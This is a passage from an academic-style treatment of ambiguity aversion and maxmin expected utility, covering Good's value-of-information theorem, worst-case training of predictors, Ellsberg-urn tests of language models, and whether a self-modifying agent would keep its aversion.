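Training can also reduce the guaranteed profit from contradictory answers about a claim and its negation. Dragonevskiy cut this profit about a hundredfold by training small models against an opponent that searched for profitable bets. In half of the runs, though, the model lowered the profit by giving uninformative answers, until he added a term that rewarded calibration.

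The evidence on preferences is more mixed. Andrews (2026) reports that Chadwick and colleagues built money pumps that extracted value from language models. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant intransitivity in every combination of model and dataset, which random errors around a single ranking could not explain. However, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models choosing between investments rarely produced cycles across separate menus.

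These tests can't distinguish ambiguity aversion from inconsistency because they use one stated number as both the buying and selling price of a bet. If a maxmin agent reported its buying prices of 0.1 for heads and 0.2 for tails, the tests would assign it a guaranteed loss of 0.35 per unit staked, although it would never sell at those prices. A test for ambiguity aversion would need separate buying and selling prices.

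## When more information lowers value

A bettor who foresees how she will react to news can avoid paying a bookmaker twice for the same bet, but she may then prefer not to hear the news. A Bayesian never prefers to avoid free news that she trusts herself to use properly. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967, but one step of his proof fails for MEU.

### Good's theorem

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, illustrate the theorem with two urns. Urn X holds 8 black marbles and 2 white ones, and urn Y holds 2 black and 8 white. A fair coin picks the urn, and a bet on black wins 3 if the marble drawn is black and loses 1 if it is white. If the bettor doesn't know which urn the coin picked, the chance of black is one half and the bet is worth 1. If she learns the urn before betting, she bets on X, where the bet is worth 2.2, and declines on Y, where it is worth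 −0.2, so her expected gain rises to 1.1.

In general, she will learn which of several events $E_k$ has happened and then choose an act $a$. Write $v(a,E_k)$ for the expected utility of $a$ given $E_k$. Good's theorem is the inequality

$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_a v(a,E_k)\;\ge\;\max_a\,\sum_k P(E_k)\,v(a,E_k),$$

with the value of choosing after the news on the left and the value of choosing without it on the right. The act that is best on average is still available after every piece of news, and she drops it only for something better. If some piece of news would change her choice for the better, the left side is strictly larger.

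"Free" here means that learning doesn't change the payoffs. Someone about to read a detective novel has good reason not to hear who the murderer is, but that information isn't free, because it spoils the book. Bradley and Steele note that Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld discuss a case of this kind in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008).

The right side of the inequality relies on an act's value before the news being the average of its values after the news. Under MEU, the worst distribution can be different after each piece of news, so the average of the later values can be lower than the earlier value. The act that was best before the news can then look bad whatever the news is, and the decision maker will drop it for an act that is worse by her original valuation.

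Bradley and Steele change the example so that news lowers the problem's value. The urns hold 10 marbles each, and the bettor knows only that 10 of the 20 are black. Before any news, black still has a chance of exactly one half, so the bet is worth 1. Once she hears which urn it is, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, a widening known as dilation. The bet's lowest expected payoff is now −1, so she declines it whichever urn she hears about. The problem is worth 0 to her with the news and 1 without it, so she would pay any amount less than 1 to avoid the news.

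### Paying to stay ignorant

The same thing happens with the urn of 40 black balls and 80 red or yellow ones. Suppose the bettor receives 10 if the ball is yellow and must also bet on black or red, which pays 10 if she is right. Without further information she chooses red, and the two bets together are worth 20/3. If someone will tell her whether the ball is yellow before she chooses, she foresees that after "not yellow" she will update prior by prior and choose black, so the two bets are worth only 10/3. She would therefore pay up to 10/3 not to be told.

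But she would also pay up to 10/3 to hear whether the ball is black, because she could then choose black if it is and red if it isn't, and win 10 for certain. So she doesn't dislike information in general, and her attitude to a report depends on what it would lead her to do.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard this as irrational. They write that a statistician who chooses not to look at all the available data should be embarrassed. They find the choice especially odd under ambiguity, because people usually keep a set of distributions when they lack reliable information, and that lack should make information more valuable. They also reject the need for commitment as an excuse, since the bettor is free to revise her set of distributions. Finally, they doubt that anyone careful enough to foresee her own reversals would remain ambiguity-averse after seeing how it harms her.

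### Replies

Siniscalchi answers that rejecting free information reflects a trade-off between the value of information in itself and the value of commitment. In the urn example we can measure the two separately. If the bettor could bind herself to choose red, hearing whether the ball is yellow would neither help nor hurt her, so the whole 10/3 drop in value comes from losing her commitment. More generally, an MEU chooser who can bind herself to a plan never loses by receiving free information, because she can plan to ignore it.

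Al-Najjar and Weinstein can accept this explanation of the loss and still object that the bettor needs commitment only because she expects to use an updating rule she now disapproves of.

A better defence is that Bayesians can be in a similar position. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, points out that Good's argument assumes the agent is certain to update by Bayes' rule. If she isn't certain, rationality can require her to refuse free and relevant information. Suppose that in the first example, with 8 black marbles in X and 2 in Y, the bettor has a probability $q$ of mixing up the urns. When she does, she declines the good bet and takes the bad one, for an average of −0.1. Hearing the news is then worth

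$$1.1(1-q)-0.1q=1.1-1.2q,$$

which is less than 1 if she mixes them up more than one time in twelve. Refusing information therefore doesn't by itself convict anyone of irrationality. But this Bayesian is guarding against a mistake, and an MEU bettor who updates prior by prior is guarding against her own rule when she applies it correctly.

Bradley and Steele would rather change the decision rule. They hold that a rational person may have a range of probabilities, but that paying to avoid free evidence looks irrational. They show that every plausible rule for choosing with a range of probabilities at least permits such payments. They settle on the rule that excludes an option only if another is better under every distribution in the range, and prove that this rule always permits accepting free evidence.

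They explain the proof by treating the set of distributions as a committee. Mrs. Black thinks all the black marbles are in urn X, and Mr. White thinks they are all in Y. Good's theorem applies to each of them, so each would want the news if they alone decided how to act on it. Under the permissive rule, the committee might follow either member afterwards. Mrs. Black values learning at −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5, depending on what the committee does after each report. The highest of these is at least what she would expect without the news. So no member can say that staying ignorant is better whatever the committee does, and the rule can't exclude learning.

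The MEU committee always takes the most pessimistic member's advice, so both members know that it will decline the bet, and both vote to stay ignorant. Bradley and Steele count this against MEU. They trace it to the fact that MEU both ranks every pair of options and violates the independence axiom, which can require an agent to pay to stay ignorant. A designer can't use their permissive rule for a worst-case objective, because the objective ranks every pair of models. The rule also leaves her without advice when it allows both learning and not learning.

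In *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) concede to their critics that the Bayesian method doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. That is fair, but an MEU chooser who turns down evidence is in no better position to form reasonable beliefs.

### Features that a learner should ignore

A doctor must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis. She knows how common each is among her patients, and she learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some districts, but she doesn't know which. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, observe that many doctors would ignore the address, and they prove that doing so gives the best worst-case result.

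Suppose 70 percent of the patients have flu, and a model predicts the probability of flu and is scored by squared error. The ambiguity set contains every joint distribution of address and disease with that overall flu rate.

| Method | Output | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the address | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Update each distribution on the address, then take the worst case | 0.5 | 0.25 |

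Whichever address the model receives, the updated probabilities of flu range from 0 to 1, so the worst-case output is one half. The errors in the table are the same under every distribution in the set. Using the address this way therefore makes the model less accurate whichever of these distributions is true, and also lowers the designer's valuation of it.

Ignoring the address gives the lowest possible worst-case error. The set includes the possibility that address and disease are unrelated, and in that case the best output is 0.7, which has an error of 0.21. The argument still works with a smaller set, as long as the designer knows the overall rate and can't rule out that the feature is irrelevant.

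If she can rule it out, she should use the feature. Suppose half the patients live in the north, where between 80 and 95 percent have flu. Since the overall rate is 70 percent, the rate in the south must be between 45 and 60 percent.

| Method | Output in the north | Output in the south | Worst expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the address | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.210 |
| Worst case separately for each region | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.205 |
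| One worst case for the whole population | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.200 |

The last method has the best worst case because it accounts for the link between flu rates in the two regions. If the rate in the south is below 60 percent, the rate in the north must be above 80 percent, and the model gains more in the north than it loses in the south.

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, describe the difference as one between two opponents. The first chooses the link between address and disease before any patient arrives, and his choices must average to the known rate. The second waits for the address and then chooses the link that is worst for that patient. Updating every distribution is the right response to the second opponent, who may gain more from the address than the doctor does. They prove that updating is also optimal when the ambiguity set is rectangular.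 In the first example with the doctor, though, a rectangular set would have to allow any overall rate of flu, so she would have to give up the one thing she knows. In a variation of the Monty Hall puzzle, the best plan is neither to update on the observation nor to ignore it.

A district's disease rate is fixed before anyone learns where a patient lives, so the designer should train against the opponent who chooses before seeing the feature. This means taking a single worst case over features and labels together. The trained predictor then gives the planned output for every input, and adding a feature can't lower its worst-case value, because the plan could have ignored that feature.

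### Whether more data can hurt

The designer usually has some data on the link. Suppose she has 1,000 patients, 700 of them with flu, and builds a confidence interval with the Hoeffding bound from the example of the two delivery routes. The interval runs from 0.661 to 0.739, and the worst-case output is 0.661. If she splits the patients among 100 districts, each with 10 patients and 7 flu cases, every interval runs from about 0.31 to 1 and every output is 0.5. If the districts don't actually differ, the split raises her expected squared error from about 0.21 to 0.25.

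With 100 patients per district, using the address can reduce her error. If half the districts have a flu rate of 0.95 and half have 0.45, and the samples match those rates, the same method with separate intervals has an error of about 0.16, compared with 0.21 if she ignores the address. So using the address increases her error only when she has too little data on each district.

Grünwald and Halpern find a milder version of the problem for a Bayesian who adopts an uninformative prior for convenience. Before seeing any data on the link, she ignores the feature too. If she then sees a single flu patient from the north and gives equal weight to all possible links, her probability of flu for the next patient from the north rises from 0.70 to

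$$\frac{4\times0.7}{0.7+3}\approx0.757.$$

If the address is irrelevant, that shift makes her predictions worse. With more data, her worst case is nearly as good as that of someone who ignores the address, and she does much better in most other cases. Good's theorem still holds under her own prior, but she has little faith in that prior.

New data can also lower a learner's valuation without making its decisions any worse. In *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, a policy maker sees a study that is right 80 percent of the time and takes the worst case after each result. She values approving her policy whatever the study finds at 0 beforehand and at −0.6 on average afterwards. But if she can act on the study, she approves after a good result and rejects after a bad one, which gains her at least 0.3 under each of her priors, so the study is still useful to her.

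The paper also extends a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that a more informative study is worth at least as much to every Bayesian as a less informative one. The extension covers people who take the worst case after seeing the data, under the two conditions on which the paper accepts that criterion. The policy maker meets these conditions if she drops her belief that the policy's average effect is zero. Studies that are right 80, 90 and 100 percent of the time are then worth 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 to her.

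### Whether a robust agent has reason to explore

A run-time agent can collect information itself, and it doesn't need optimism about the unknown to do so. Suppose it has $T$ rounds left and can take a safe 0.5 in each, or try a machine that either always pays 1 or never pays. If the machine is good with probability $w$, trying it once and then keeping the better option is worth

$$wT+(1-w)\,\frac{T-1}{2},$$

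which exceeds the safe total of $T/2$ whenever $w$ is greater than $1/(T+1)$. An agent that follows MEU with $w$ between 0.05 and 0.5 uses the lower end, so it tries the machine only if at least 20 rounds remain. A Bayesian at the middle of the range needs 3. If the range starts at zero, the MEU agent never tries the machine, however long it will run.

The agent also has no reason to explore if its ambiguity set is rectangular from round to round, meaning that the machine may be good or bad in each round regardless of what it was before. Even after a hundred payouts in a row, the worst case for the next round is still a 5 percent chance of a payout. Likewise, in a robust Markov decision process whose designer never shrinks the transition sets, an action that yields less reward but more knowledge is just worse. A designer who wants such an agent to explore has to give it a set of hypotheses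 that observations can rule out, as Kosoy's algorithm for the traffic lights does.

A robot that recomputes its worst case after every sensor reading, and foresees that it will, might even use resources to keep a sensor switched off. It can be in the same position as the bettor with the 20 marbles, who does better by her own standard if nobody names the urn. The robot has no reason to do this if it computes one plan in advance and follows it, or if it uses the infra-Bayesian update, which takes into account the reward the plan would have received had the reading been different. In both cases, the robot can plan to ignore the sensor, so switching it on never lowers the value of its best plan.

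## Whether a model trained on the worst case acts as an ambiguity-averse agent

A robot that recomputes its worst case after every sensor reading keeps using its ambiguity set as it operates. A trained predictor usually doesn't, because its designer used an ambiguity set during training and then froze the parameters. The training objective therefore doesn't determine whether the finished model avoids unknown odds, and we have to look at its choices to find out.

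### The same model from a single belief

Suppose a designer trains a model to state the probability of each colour for a ball drawn from the urn with 40 black balls and 80 red or yellow ones. She minimizes the model's worst-case log loss over every possible mix. The best probability for black is one third. If the model gave red a lower probability than yellow, its loss would be highest when all 80 were red, and if it gave yellow the lower probability, its loss would be highest when all 80 were yellow. It therefore does best by giving red and yellow one third each.

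A program that bets by these probabilities is indifferent between black and red, and between black-or-yellow and red-or-yellow. The designer's set allowed anywhere from 0 to 80 red balls, but the program bets as if the urn held 40 balls of each colour. If the designer had known that at most 30 balls were red, the model would give red 1/4 and yellow 5/12, and the program would choose black over red and black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow. One distribution explains both choices, even though it gives red a low probability.

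The general result behind this is the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved for two-person games in 1928. Suppose the designer picks a model and an opponent picks a distribution from her ambiguity set. She can't do better by moving first than by moving second, because an opponent who moves second can react to her model. The theorem gives conditions under which the order makes no difference. Roughly, she must be able to blend any two models into one whose loss is no higher than the average of theirs, and he must be able to mix any two distributions. He then has a least favourable distribution to pick first, and her worst-case model is a best reply to it. A Bayesian who believed in that distribution could have trained the same model.

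Under log loss or squared error, a Bayesian who believes the least favourable distribution has a unique best model, so it gives the same answers as the worst-case designer's model on every input that can occur under that distribution. If the model chooses among bets, several choices can tie under the least favourable distribution, and worst-case training selects a particular combination of them.

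### When no single belief fits

The theorem can fail if the designer can't mix her options. In Soares's coin bet, calling either heads or tails might lose 6 cents on average, but whatever the coin's bias, one of the two calls gains at least 5 cents on average. If a model must answer "heads", "tails" or "decline", declining gives it the best worst case, yet declining is not the best answer under any single belief. This problem has no saddle point, meaning no pair of model and distribution in which each is the best reply to the other.

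Neural networks don't satisfy the theorem's conditions either, since averaging the parameters of two networks rarely gives a network that averages their outputs. A network trained on the worst case may therefore not be the best network for any one distribution. If the network is large enough to represent almost any blend of outputs, and training finds the worst-case solution, it should be close to the best for some distribution.

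Taking a new worst case for every decision produces the Ellsberg pattern more directly. Suppose the designer trains a model to choose between bets at the urn, where the bets with unknown odds now pay 11 and the others pay 10.

| Worst case over mixes of balls | Black (10) or red (11) | Red-or-yellow (10) or black-or-yellow (11) |
|---|---|---|
| One for both choices together | red | black-or-yellow |
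| One for each choice separately | black | red-or-yellow |

With a single worst case for the total payoff, the model takes both unknown bets because they hedge each other. Their expected payoffs add up to 11 whatever the mix of colours, while those of the two known bets add up to 10. A Bayesian who thinks there are 40 balls of each colour makes the same choices. With separate worst cases, the lowest expected payoff is 0 for the bet on red and 11/3 for the bet on black-or-yellow, so the model takes the known odds both times and gives up the extra payment. No belief about the number of red balls can explain both of these choices, since the first requires expecting fewer than about 36 and the second more than about 47.

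So two designers with the same urn in mind and the same ambiguity set can produce models that make opposite choices, depending on whether one distribution must apply to all of a model's decisions.

### A test with the winning colour swapped

An observer who has only the finished model can detect ambiguity aversion only through choices that no single belief can explain. A simple test uses two urns, one with 25 red and 25 black balls and the other with 50 red and black balls in an unknown mix. The model chooses which urn to draw from when red wins $30, then chooses again when black wins $30. A pessimistic Bayesian who thinks the second urn is short of red will take the known urn the first time and the unknown urn the second, whereas an ambiguity-averse chooser will take the known urn both times.

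Even that isn't conclusive, because someone who puts the chance of red at exactly one half is indifferent between the urns and might always break ties in favour of the known one. Raising the prize on the unknown urn to $31 removes the tie. Choosing the known urn both times would then require a chance of red both below 0.484 and above 0.516, which is impossible. The prize at which the model switches to the unknown urn measures how strong the aversion is. An MEU chooser whose range for red runs from 0.4 to 0.6 keeps choosing the known urn until the unknown one pays $37.50, while someone who was only breaking ties switches at $31.

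Dembo and colleagues describe a version of the test in which people divide money among three assets. One asset has a known one-third chance of paying off and the middle price. The other two have unknown chances, and they swap the highest and lowest prices between rounds. If someone buys more of the known asset than of either other asset in both rounds, and more of the cheaper unknown asset than the more expensive one, she would have to think each unknown asset has less than a one-third chance of paying off, but their chances add up to two thirds. The test also measures how much of her budget a subject moves, which a choice between two urns doesn't.

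### Agents that learned to avoid the unfamiliar

*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) is the best-known attempt to train an attitude to ambiguity into an agent. It starts from meta-training, in which an agent with a memory plays many short tasks drawn at random and training raises its average reward across them. The agent is not told which task it is in, so to score well it has to infer this from what it has seen so far. Its best strategy is to act like a Bayesian whose prior matches the frequency of the tasks. Earlier work had found that trained agents do behave this way, so standard meta-training produces ambiguity-neutral agents.

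To change that, Grau-Moya and colleagues needed to give the agent a way to detect unfamiliarity. They trained 20 agents separately, each from different random starting parameters, on choices between two urns of ten marbles. Green marbles gave a reward of 1, red ones −1 and white ones 0. The agents' estimates converged for urns with these colours but differed for other colours, because nothing in training had fixed those estimates.

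They then trained a further agent that saw only the average and spread of the 20 estimates for each urn, not the marbles. Its training included blue marbles, which the 20 had not been trained on. The reward for blue was −1, 0, 1 or 2, depending on the run. In the test, the agent chose between an urn of white marbles and one that mixed red and green marbles with yellow ones, which no part of the system had been trained on. The 20 estimates differed more when there were more yellow marbles. An agent trained with a reward of −1 for blue chose the white urn more often as the number of yellow marbles grew, while an agent trained with a high reward for blue chose the mixed urn more often.

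The results were similar when the agents could learn an urn's contents only by drawing from it, over 20 draws. They also held in a simple grid world, where an agent collected marbles in a room and first met grey ones in the test. The agents with bad experience of blue collected fewer grey marbles than those with good experience, and missed a few more of the valuable green ones because they had to walk around both red and grey marbles.

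This training never used a worst-case objective. The agent on top maximized its average reward, and the rewards for blue marbles determined whether it avoided or sought out the unfamiliar. Grau-Moya and colleagues see that as an advantage, because a fixed trait would not explain why someone might drive more cautiously after a cycling accident. But it also means a Bayesian could explain the cautious agents' choices by supposing they expect to lose money on unfamiliar marbles.

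Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that swapping the payoffs of two colours would rule out an explanation by a single prior, but their main experiments don't include a swap. One could add a second urn on which every yellow marble pays the opposite of its unknown value. An agent that thinks yellow pays −1 should want that urn. But the agent on top sees only the averages and spreads of the 20 estimates, so if the estimates differed as much for the reversed urn, it would probably avoid both. It would then show ambiguity aversion that no single prior explains, because it had learned in one environment that unfamiliar bets go badly and kept avoiding them in another. Al-Najjar and Weinstein give much the same reason for people's choices at Ellsberg's urn.

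A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to worst-case training. Here the environment worked against the agent's own expectations. If $T(o)$ is the true probability of an outcome and $V(o)$ the agent's estimate of its value, the outcome occurred in training with probability proportional to

$$T(o)\,e^{\beta V(o)}.$$

With $\beta=-1$, the opponent makes an urn of five green and five red marbles yield green about 12 percent of the time. The worst distribution under Hansen and Sargent's relative-entropy penalty has the same form, with $\beta=-1/\lambda$. Agents trained with $\beta=-1$ chose the urn with a sure payoff most of the time, even when they could see every marble in the other urn. Training against the opponent had made them averse to risk at known odds. Someone who uses Hansen and Sargent's penalty values bets the same way when her reference model covers all the available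 bets.

### Language models that choose the known urn

Researchers have since given Ellsberg's question to language models, which learn from human writing and then from human feedback. As far as is known, no developer trained the tested models to have a particular attitude to ambiguity, so the models' answers show what attitude a designer might find in a model before she applies a worst-case objective.

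In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested versions of the open models Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3. One prompt offers a choice between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn of 50 balls with no stated ratio. Either urn pays $30 if the ball drawn is red. They varied the prize and shuffled the order of the options. Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, far more often than people do. In the experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues, 45 percent of subjects who had seen no explanation and had no hedge took the known odds, although those were slightly worse than even.

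The exception was the Instruct version of Olmo3-7B, which at first seemed neutral. Tak and colleagues found that it mostly followed the order of the options, so it wasn't responding to the odds.

The models almost always chose the known urn, but the test can't show how strong their preference is. Both urns pay the same prize, so a model that puts the chance of red in the unknown urn at one half or slightly less could choose the known one every time. Tak and colleagues also had the models always give their most probable answer instead of sampling, which turns a slight preference into a unanimous result. The prize is only for drawing red, so the test doesn't rule out a belief that the unknown urn has few red balls.

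The models' other choices suggest that they weren't simply pessimistic about gambles. When Qwen3-4B was given explicit odds and wrote out its reasoning before answering, it followed expected value closely and took the stated probabilities almost exactly at face value. Its preference for the known urn was also easy to shift. It chose that urn less often when Tak and colleagues added a direction associated with sadness to its internal activity, and slightly more often when they asked it to act sad.

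Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, worked with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024. He built 30 urn gambles that paid between nothing and $3, in three grades of ambiguity, and collected 300 choices from each model at each of five temperatures. (Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words.) He then estimated how reliably each model chose the gamble with the highest expected utility, using a rule in which an option's probability is proportional to

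$$e^{\alpha\,\times\,\text{expected utility}}.$$

At $\alpha=0$ the choices are random, and at a large $\alpha$ the model nearly always takes the best option. GPT-4o's $\alpha$ fell from about 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at temperature 1.5. For two gambles whose expected utilities differ by 0.05, on a scale where \$0 is 0 and \$3 is 1, this drop lowers the odds of choosing the better one from about 250 to 1 down to 14 to 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimates moved between 53 and 85 with no clear trend.

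Helzner states that his method can't test for ambiguity aversion because it assumes expected utility from the start, so these figures aren't evidence that the models are Bayesians. The method estimates the models' beliefs from their choices and can assign almost any pattern of beliefs to each of the 30 gambles. If a model avoided the ambiguous gambles, the method could attribute this to low expectations of each one. It doesn't require the belief behind a bet on red to agree with the belief behind a bet on black from the same urn, which is what the colour swap checks.

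### Whether the models are imitating people

The urn question is a textbook example, and textbooks report that most people choose the known urn. A language model may just be reproducing that answer. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. They asked twelve models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families 16 questions from the psychology literature, six about preferences and ten about beliefs, and collected 100 answers to each question from each model. The models are all several generations old now.

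On preferences, the newer and larger models behaved more like people. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. On beliefs, the newer and larger models behaved less like people, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten questions. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback is part of the reason, because it teaches a model what people like but not what is true. They also found that telling a model to think like a rational investor who maximizes expected utility made its answers somewhat more rational.

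These totals cover preferences in general, so they make imitation plausible but don't show that it explains the urn answers. The near-unanimous preference for the known urn is at most weak evidence against imitation, since a model that always gives its most probable answer will repeat the majority's choice every time.

The imitation account has trouble explaining why the models failed to reproduce other well-known human patterns. People usually ask more for an object they own than they would pay to get it. Qwen3-4B did the opposite. Its average selling price was $5.17 for objects with a buying price of $7.89. It also showed little of the human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Both patterns are as familiar from textbooks as Ellsberg's urn, so imitation can't fully explain the results unless something in training preserved the Ellsberg pattern and not the other two.

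Researchers could ask the question without urns. A model could choose between two suppliers, one with a long record of delivering on time half the time and one with no record. The swap would be a contract that pays out when the supplier is late. If the model's preference for known odds disappeared here, it had probably learned an answer to the famous urn question. Comparing the same model before and after training on human feedback would test the conjecture of Bini and colleagues.

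### What would show that the objective did it

If a designer trains a language model on the worst case and then finds that it avoids unknown odds, she can't conclude much, because it may have avoided them before that training. She would need to train two copies with the same data and settings, one on the average case and the other on the worst case. If only the second chooses the urn with known odds whichever colour is set to win, even when the unknown urn pays a little more, she has some evidence that the worst-case objective caused the aversion.

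A third copy, trained on the least favourable distribution alone, would help her interpret the result. If it behaves like the worst-case copy, the objective has probably only selected a pessimistic belief, and both copies should reverse their choice when the winning colour changes.

Another test is to vary the size of the ambiguity set. Suppose the training takes a separate worst case for every choice, and the chance of red ranges over an interval centred on one half. If the interval runs from 0.45 to 0.55, the model should switch to the unknown urn when its prize rises from $30 to about $33.33. If the interval runs from 0.3 to 0.7, it should switch only at $50. A premium that grew in this way would be hard to explain by imitation, because all the copies would have learned from the same text.

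The designer should also test choices unrelated to the training problems, because a model that has learned to avoid urns with unknown contents may have learned a rule that applies only to urns. If it also preferred known odds when choosing among suppliers, medical treatments and wagers, that would look more like a general aversion to ambiguity.

Ordinary DRO gives little reason to expect the trained model to be ambiguity-averse, because its ambiguity set seldom concerns the odds of bets the model will later make. In the preference training of Kim and colleagues, the worst case is over what raters would say, and it makes the model less confident where they disagree. Suppose the prompt is the urn question, and most but not all raters prefer the answer that picks the known urn. Worst-case training would then leave the model slightly less inclined to endorse ambiguity aversion than ordinary training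 would.

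## Whether a self-modifying agent would keep its ambiguity aversion

A program that can edit its own code, or write its replacement, could also change its attitude to unknown odds. If an ambiguity-averse agent would remove its aversion as soon as it could, that would be a serious objection to the aversion, because the agent would be rejecting it by its own standard rather than a Bayesian's. In 2014, a commenter on Soares's posts about Knightian uncertainty argued that an agent that follows MEU would do this.

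### Two coins

Soares's bet costs $0.50 and pays $1.10 for a correct call on a coin whose chance of heads, $p$, lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose that the toss of a separate coin, known to be fair, now decides which call the agent may make. If the fair coin lands heads, the agent may bet on heads, and if it lands tails, the agent may bet on tails. The agent can adopt one of four policies, with these expected gains in cents:

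| Policy | $p=0.4$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.6$ | MEU value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept either bet | +5 | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Accept only the heads bet | −3 | +2.5 | +8 | −3 |
| Accept only the tails bet | +8 | +2.5 | −3 | −3 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before seeing the fair coin, the agent's best plan is to accept either bet. Once it has seen the coin, only one bet remains. That bet's worst case is −6 cents, so an agent following MEU refuses it. An agent that foresees this refusal expects to end up with nothing, so it would pay up to 5 cents beforehand for a rewrite that makes it accept.

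As in Raiffa's hedge, the unknown odds cancel out because the agent has a 50% chance of winning whatever $p$ is. Someone in the same discussion objected that they can't cancel because the agent will get only one of the two bets, but the calculation assumes only that $p$ doesn't depend on how the fair coin lands.

### What the agent would rewrite

An MEU agent judges possible successors by their worst cases. Two kinds of successor would accept both bets here. One is a Bayesian who assigns heads and tails equal probability. The other still follows MEU but uses it once, to choose a complete plan, and then carries out that plan.

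Now suppose there is no fair coin and the agent will only be offered the heads bet. The Bayesian successor accepts it, with a worst case of −6 cents. The planning successor refuses and gets 0. The agent therefore prefers the planning successor, which no longer reverses its plans but still avoids unknown odds.

A reply to the commenter made a similar point about an agent that can work out which problem it faces before it chooses a plan. The planning successor refuses a lone heads bet and a lone tails bet, but accepts when a fair coin toss determines the side. No single belief about the coin of unknown bias explains both refusals, since refusing heads requires a chance of heads below 0.455 and refusing tails requires one above 0.545.

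The result changes if the agent has to rewrite itself earlier. Suppose it doesn't yet know which of these three problems is coming and gives each a probability of one third. A successor that accepts every bet is worth 5 cents under every bias. A successor that waits to see the problem and refuses the lone bets is worth 1.67 cents. The agent would install the first, which behaves like the even-odds Bayesian.

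### When the successor acts like a Bayesian

The commenter also claimed more generally that any agent whose rule isn't "generalized Bayesian" does strictly worse than some agent whose rule is. ("Generalized" allows priors whose weights don't add up to one, such as equal weight on every number.) This is true for the two coins, since no prior over the bias makes refusing both bets the best choice, and accepting both earns 5 cents more whatever the bias is.

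The claim relies on lotteries, though. When the agent may call either side, no belief makes declining the best choice, but only a random call does better than declining at every bias. The claim also concerns one known problem at a time, so the prior can differ between problems. And as the commenter acknowledged, a Bayesian can refuse whichever bet turns up if she thinks the offer is evidence about the coin's bias. If she believes that a bookmaker offers the heads bet only when the chance of heads is 0.4, and the tails bet only when it is 0.6, each bet is worth −6 cents to her.

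The successor's prior depends on the problem, as a slightly richer example shows. The agent will receive one offer of a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin lands on a named side. The price is equally likely to be anything from zero to a dollar. An agent that applies MEU after seeing the offer buys a ticket on either side if it costs less than 40 cents. Before the offer, the agent can compare that policy with the one that is best by its own standard.

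| Chance that the ticket is on heads | Worst-case gain from deciding after the offer | Worst-case gain of the best successor | Chance of heads on which that successor acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.0 cents | 8.0 cents | 0.40 |
| 55% | 11.6 cents | 12.4 cents | 0.45 |
| 50% | 12.0 cents | 12.5 cents | 0.50 |

In each row the best successor is a Bayesian, as we would expect from the minimax theorem. But the successor's probability of heads changes with the mix of tickets, even though the mix is not evidence about the coin. The agent chose the successor's prior to suit the offers it expects, so it would want to edit the successor again if the mix changed.

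If the agent has no idea how likely each kind of ticket is, and takes the worst case over that too, it has no reason to change. Buying either ticket for less than 40 cents guarantees it 8 cents, and no other policy guarantees as much. A Bayesian could match this behaviour only by treating the offer of a ticket as evidence against that ticket.

Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, calls a decision theory self-undermining if it would rule itself out when someone used it to choose among decision theories. His agent knows that it will face two options whose payoffs depend on which of two states is true, and that each payoff is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. He compares MEU, which he calls Γ-maximin, with maximizing expected utility at the midpoint of the agent's range of probabilities. The midpoint rule has the better worst case for every range he plots that starts at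 zero, and for the range from 0.1 to 0.3, so in these cases MEU recommends the midpoint rule over itself. He also finds examples of this with three states and with three options.

The same result is easy to show when the range is centred on one half. Both states have the same spread of payoffs, so someone who uses the midpoint has the same expected payoff whatever the true probability is. No rule can do better than the midpoint rule when that probability is one half, so no rule can have a better worst case.

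Pettigrew concludes that a self-undermining theory can't be correct, because using the correct theory could never be irrational for an ideal agent. But his result is about applying MEU separately to each problem. If an agent instead applies MEU once to its whole future policy, no successor's policy can have a higher worst case than the one it picks, so the rule passes his test. The drawback is that its choice in one problem then depends on which other problems it might have faced, as in the ticket example.

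The test also depends on the agent knowing how its future decision problems are distributed. Pettigrew finds that maximin, which ranks options by their worst outcomes and uses no probabilities, does recommend itself. Whatever theory the agent adopts, it might face a problem in which every option yields nothing, so all theories have the same worst case and maximin ranks them equally. This is weak support, because it gives the agent no reason to prefer one theory to another. A critic in the discussion *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities* similarly complains that once the set of probabilities is wide enough to reflect real ignorance, every action looks catastrophic and the agent merely picks the least catastrophic one.

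### Agents with no reason to change

Some ambiguity-averse agents would not modify themselves. One example is an agent with a rectangular set of probability distributions, which allows any combination of step-by-step probabilities. Its set has to include the possibility that the coin of unknown bias leans towards tails when the fair coin lands heads and towards heads when the fair coin lands tails. Accepting either bet is then worth −6 cents both in advance and afterwards. The agent always refuses and never regrets a plan, but it gives up an expected 5 cents under every fixed bias. An agent's satisfaction with its own rule is therefore poor evidence that the rule is good.

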